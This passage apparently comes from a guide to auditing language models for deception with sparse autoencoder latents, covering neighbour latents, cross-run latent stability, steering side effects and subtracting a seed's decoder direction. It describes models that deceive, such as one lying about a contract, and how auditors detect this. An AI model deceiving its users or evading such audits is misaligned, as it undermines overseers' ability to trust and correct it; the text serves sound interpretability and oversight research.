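It is better to compare the seed and the neighbour on texts chosen for the property, including honest texts on the same subjects.

| Where the neighbour is active | Likely explanation | What to do |
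|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts that leave the seed inactive | Splitting or absorption | Keep it |
| The same deceptive texts as the seed | Near-duplicate | Count the pair once |
| Honest and deceptive texts on one subject | Shared subject | Discard it |
| None of the texts | Dead, or too specific for the sample | Try more varied texts |

The comparison matters most for neighbours that have already counted as relevant in a score such as precision at k, which near-duplicates can inflate.

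### Dictionaries from different training runs

Training a dictionary from different random starting numbers can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in those numbers. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of latents active, varied more between runs than the ReLU design described earlier, even at the same sparsity.

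The overlap can be much higher. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly all the other runs, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

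Gerasimov and colleagues called latents unstable if they reappeared in at most 5% of runs and stable if they reappeared in at least 95%.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Labels that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details, such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. This is reassuring for audits, since a latent for a broad idea like secrecy is more likely to reappear than one for a few letters, though this might not hold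 for a latent for a rare kind of concealment.

An unstable latent isn't always noise. Although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same directions in every run. Suppose one run represents a plane with two perpendicular latents, and another run uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Each latent then has a cosine of 0.71 or −0.71 with each latent in the other run, and neither run is more correct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a similar argument about continuous concepts, which different sets of latents can cover equally well. It also warns that a latent from such a set, inspected alone, can be meaningless or seem to have a false meaning.

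The auditor can check the results by repeating the search in a second dictionary, trained on the same layer from a different initialization. The seed latent's decoder vector can serve as the query, so the auditor doesn't need to find the seed again. Subjects that appear near that vector in both dictionaries are more trustworthy than those that appear in only one. In the GPT-2 experiment, a third or fourth dictionary would usually have added little, since most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. If no second run exists, a dictionary of another width can help, but a latent might then be missing only because the width changed.

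An auditor can still use a neighbour that fails this check, with the dictionary that contains it, if it is reliably active on deceptive texts and inactive on honest ones. But the failure is a reason not to treat that latent as one of the model's basic concepts.

### Crowded neighbourhoods and steering

A crowded neighbourhood gives an auditor more latents to read, but can make steering harder to interpret. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether a latent's statistics predict side effects before anyone steers with it. Duan sampled 300 latents from a dictionary for each of four models and added each latent's decoder vector to the activations on a range of texts. Duan then measured how many latents in a later layer changed, and how consistently steering shifted the model's token scores across texts.

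Decoder crowding is the average absolute cosine between a latent and its closest neighbours. It was the best single predictor in only some of the tests.

| Model | Best single predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Decoder crowding | Later latents changed | 0.47 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on token scores | Later latents changed | 0.39 |
| Pythia-70M | Decoder crowding | Consistency | −0.36 |
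| Gemma 2 2B | Length of encoder vector | Consistency | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct effect on token scores | Later latents changed | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Length of decoder vector | Consistency | 0.37 |

Steering with latents from crowded regions tended to disturb more of the later latents in GPT-2 Small and to have less consistent effects in Pythia-70M. This makes sense because a push along one decoder vector is also a partial push along its neighbours. But crowding wasn't the leading predictor in the larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so an isolated latent may not steer cleanly in them.

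Duan also used the geometry of GPT-2 latents to predict which new ones would steer cleanly. Steering the 32 with the best predictions changed 13% fewer later latents, relative to the size of the effect on the output, than steering the 32 with the worst. In Gemma 2 2B, choosing latents by geometry alone brought no significant improvement. The statistics take little enough compute to use for deciding which neighbours to steer first, but they can't replace the steering test.

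Overlap between decoder vectors also makes it easy to give a neighbour credit for the seed's effect. An auditor can subtract the shared part before steering. For decoder vectors of length 1, the remainder is

r = d_neighbour − cos(d_neighbour, d_seed) × d_seed

With a cosine of 0.6, r has a length of 0.8, so the auditor should rescale it to length 1 before comparing it with the seed and with random latents. If steering along r still changes how the model deceives, the neighbour has an effect that its similarity to the seed doesn't explain. If the effect disappears, the neighbour probably worked only because it resembled the seed.

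A neighbour can be worth keeping even if the part of its decoder vector that differs from the seed's has no effect on the behaviour of interest. For example, subtracting a deception seed from a latent for deception in a legal setting leaves only the legal part, and there is no reason to expect that part to make a model more or less honest. But the latent could still be the only one in the dictionary that is active when the model lies about a contract.
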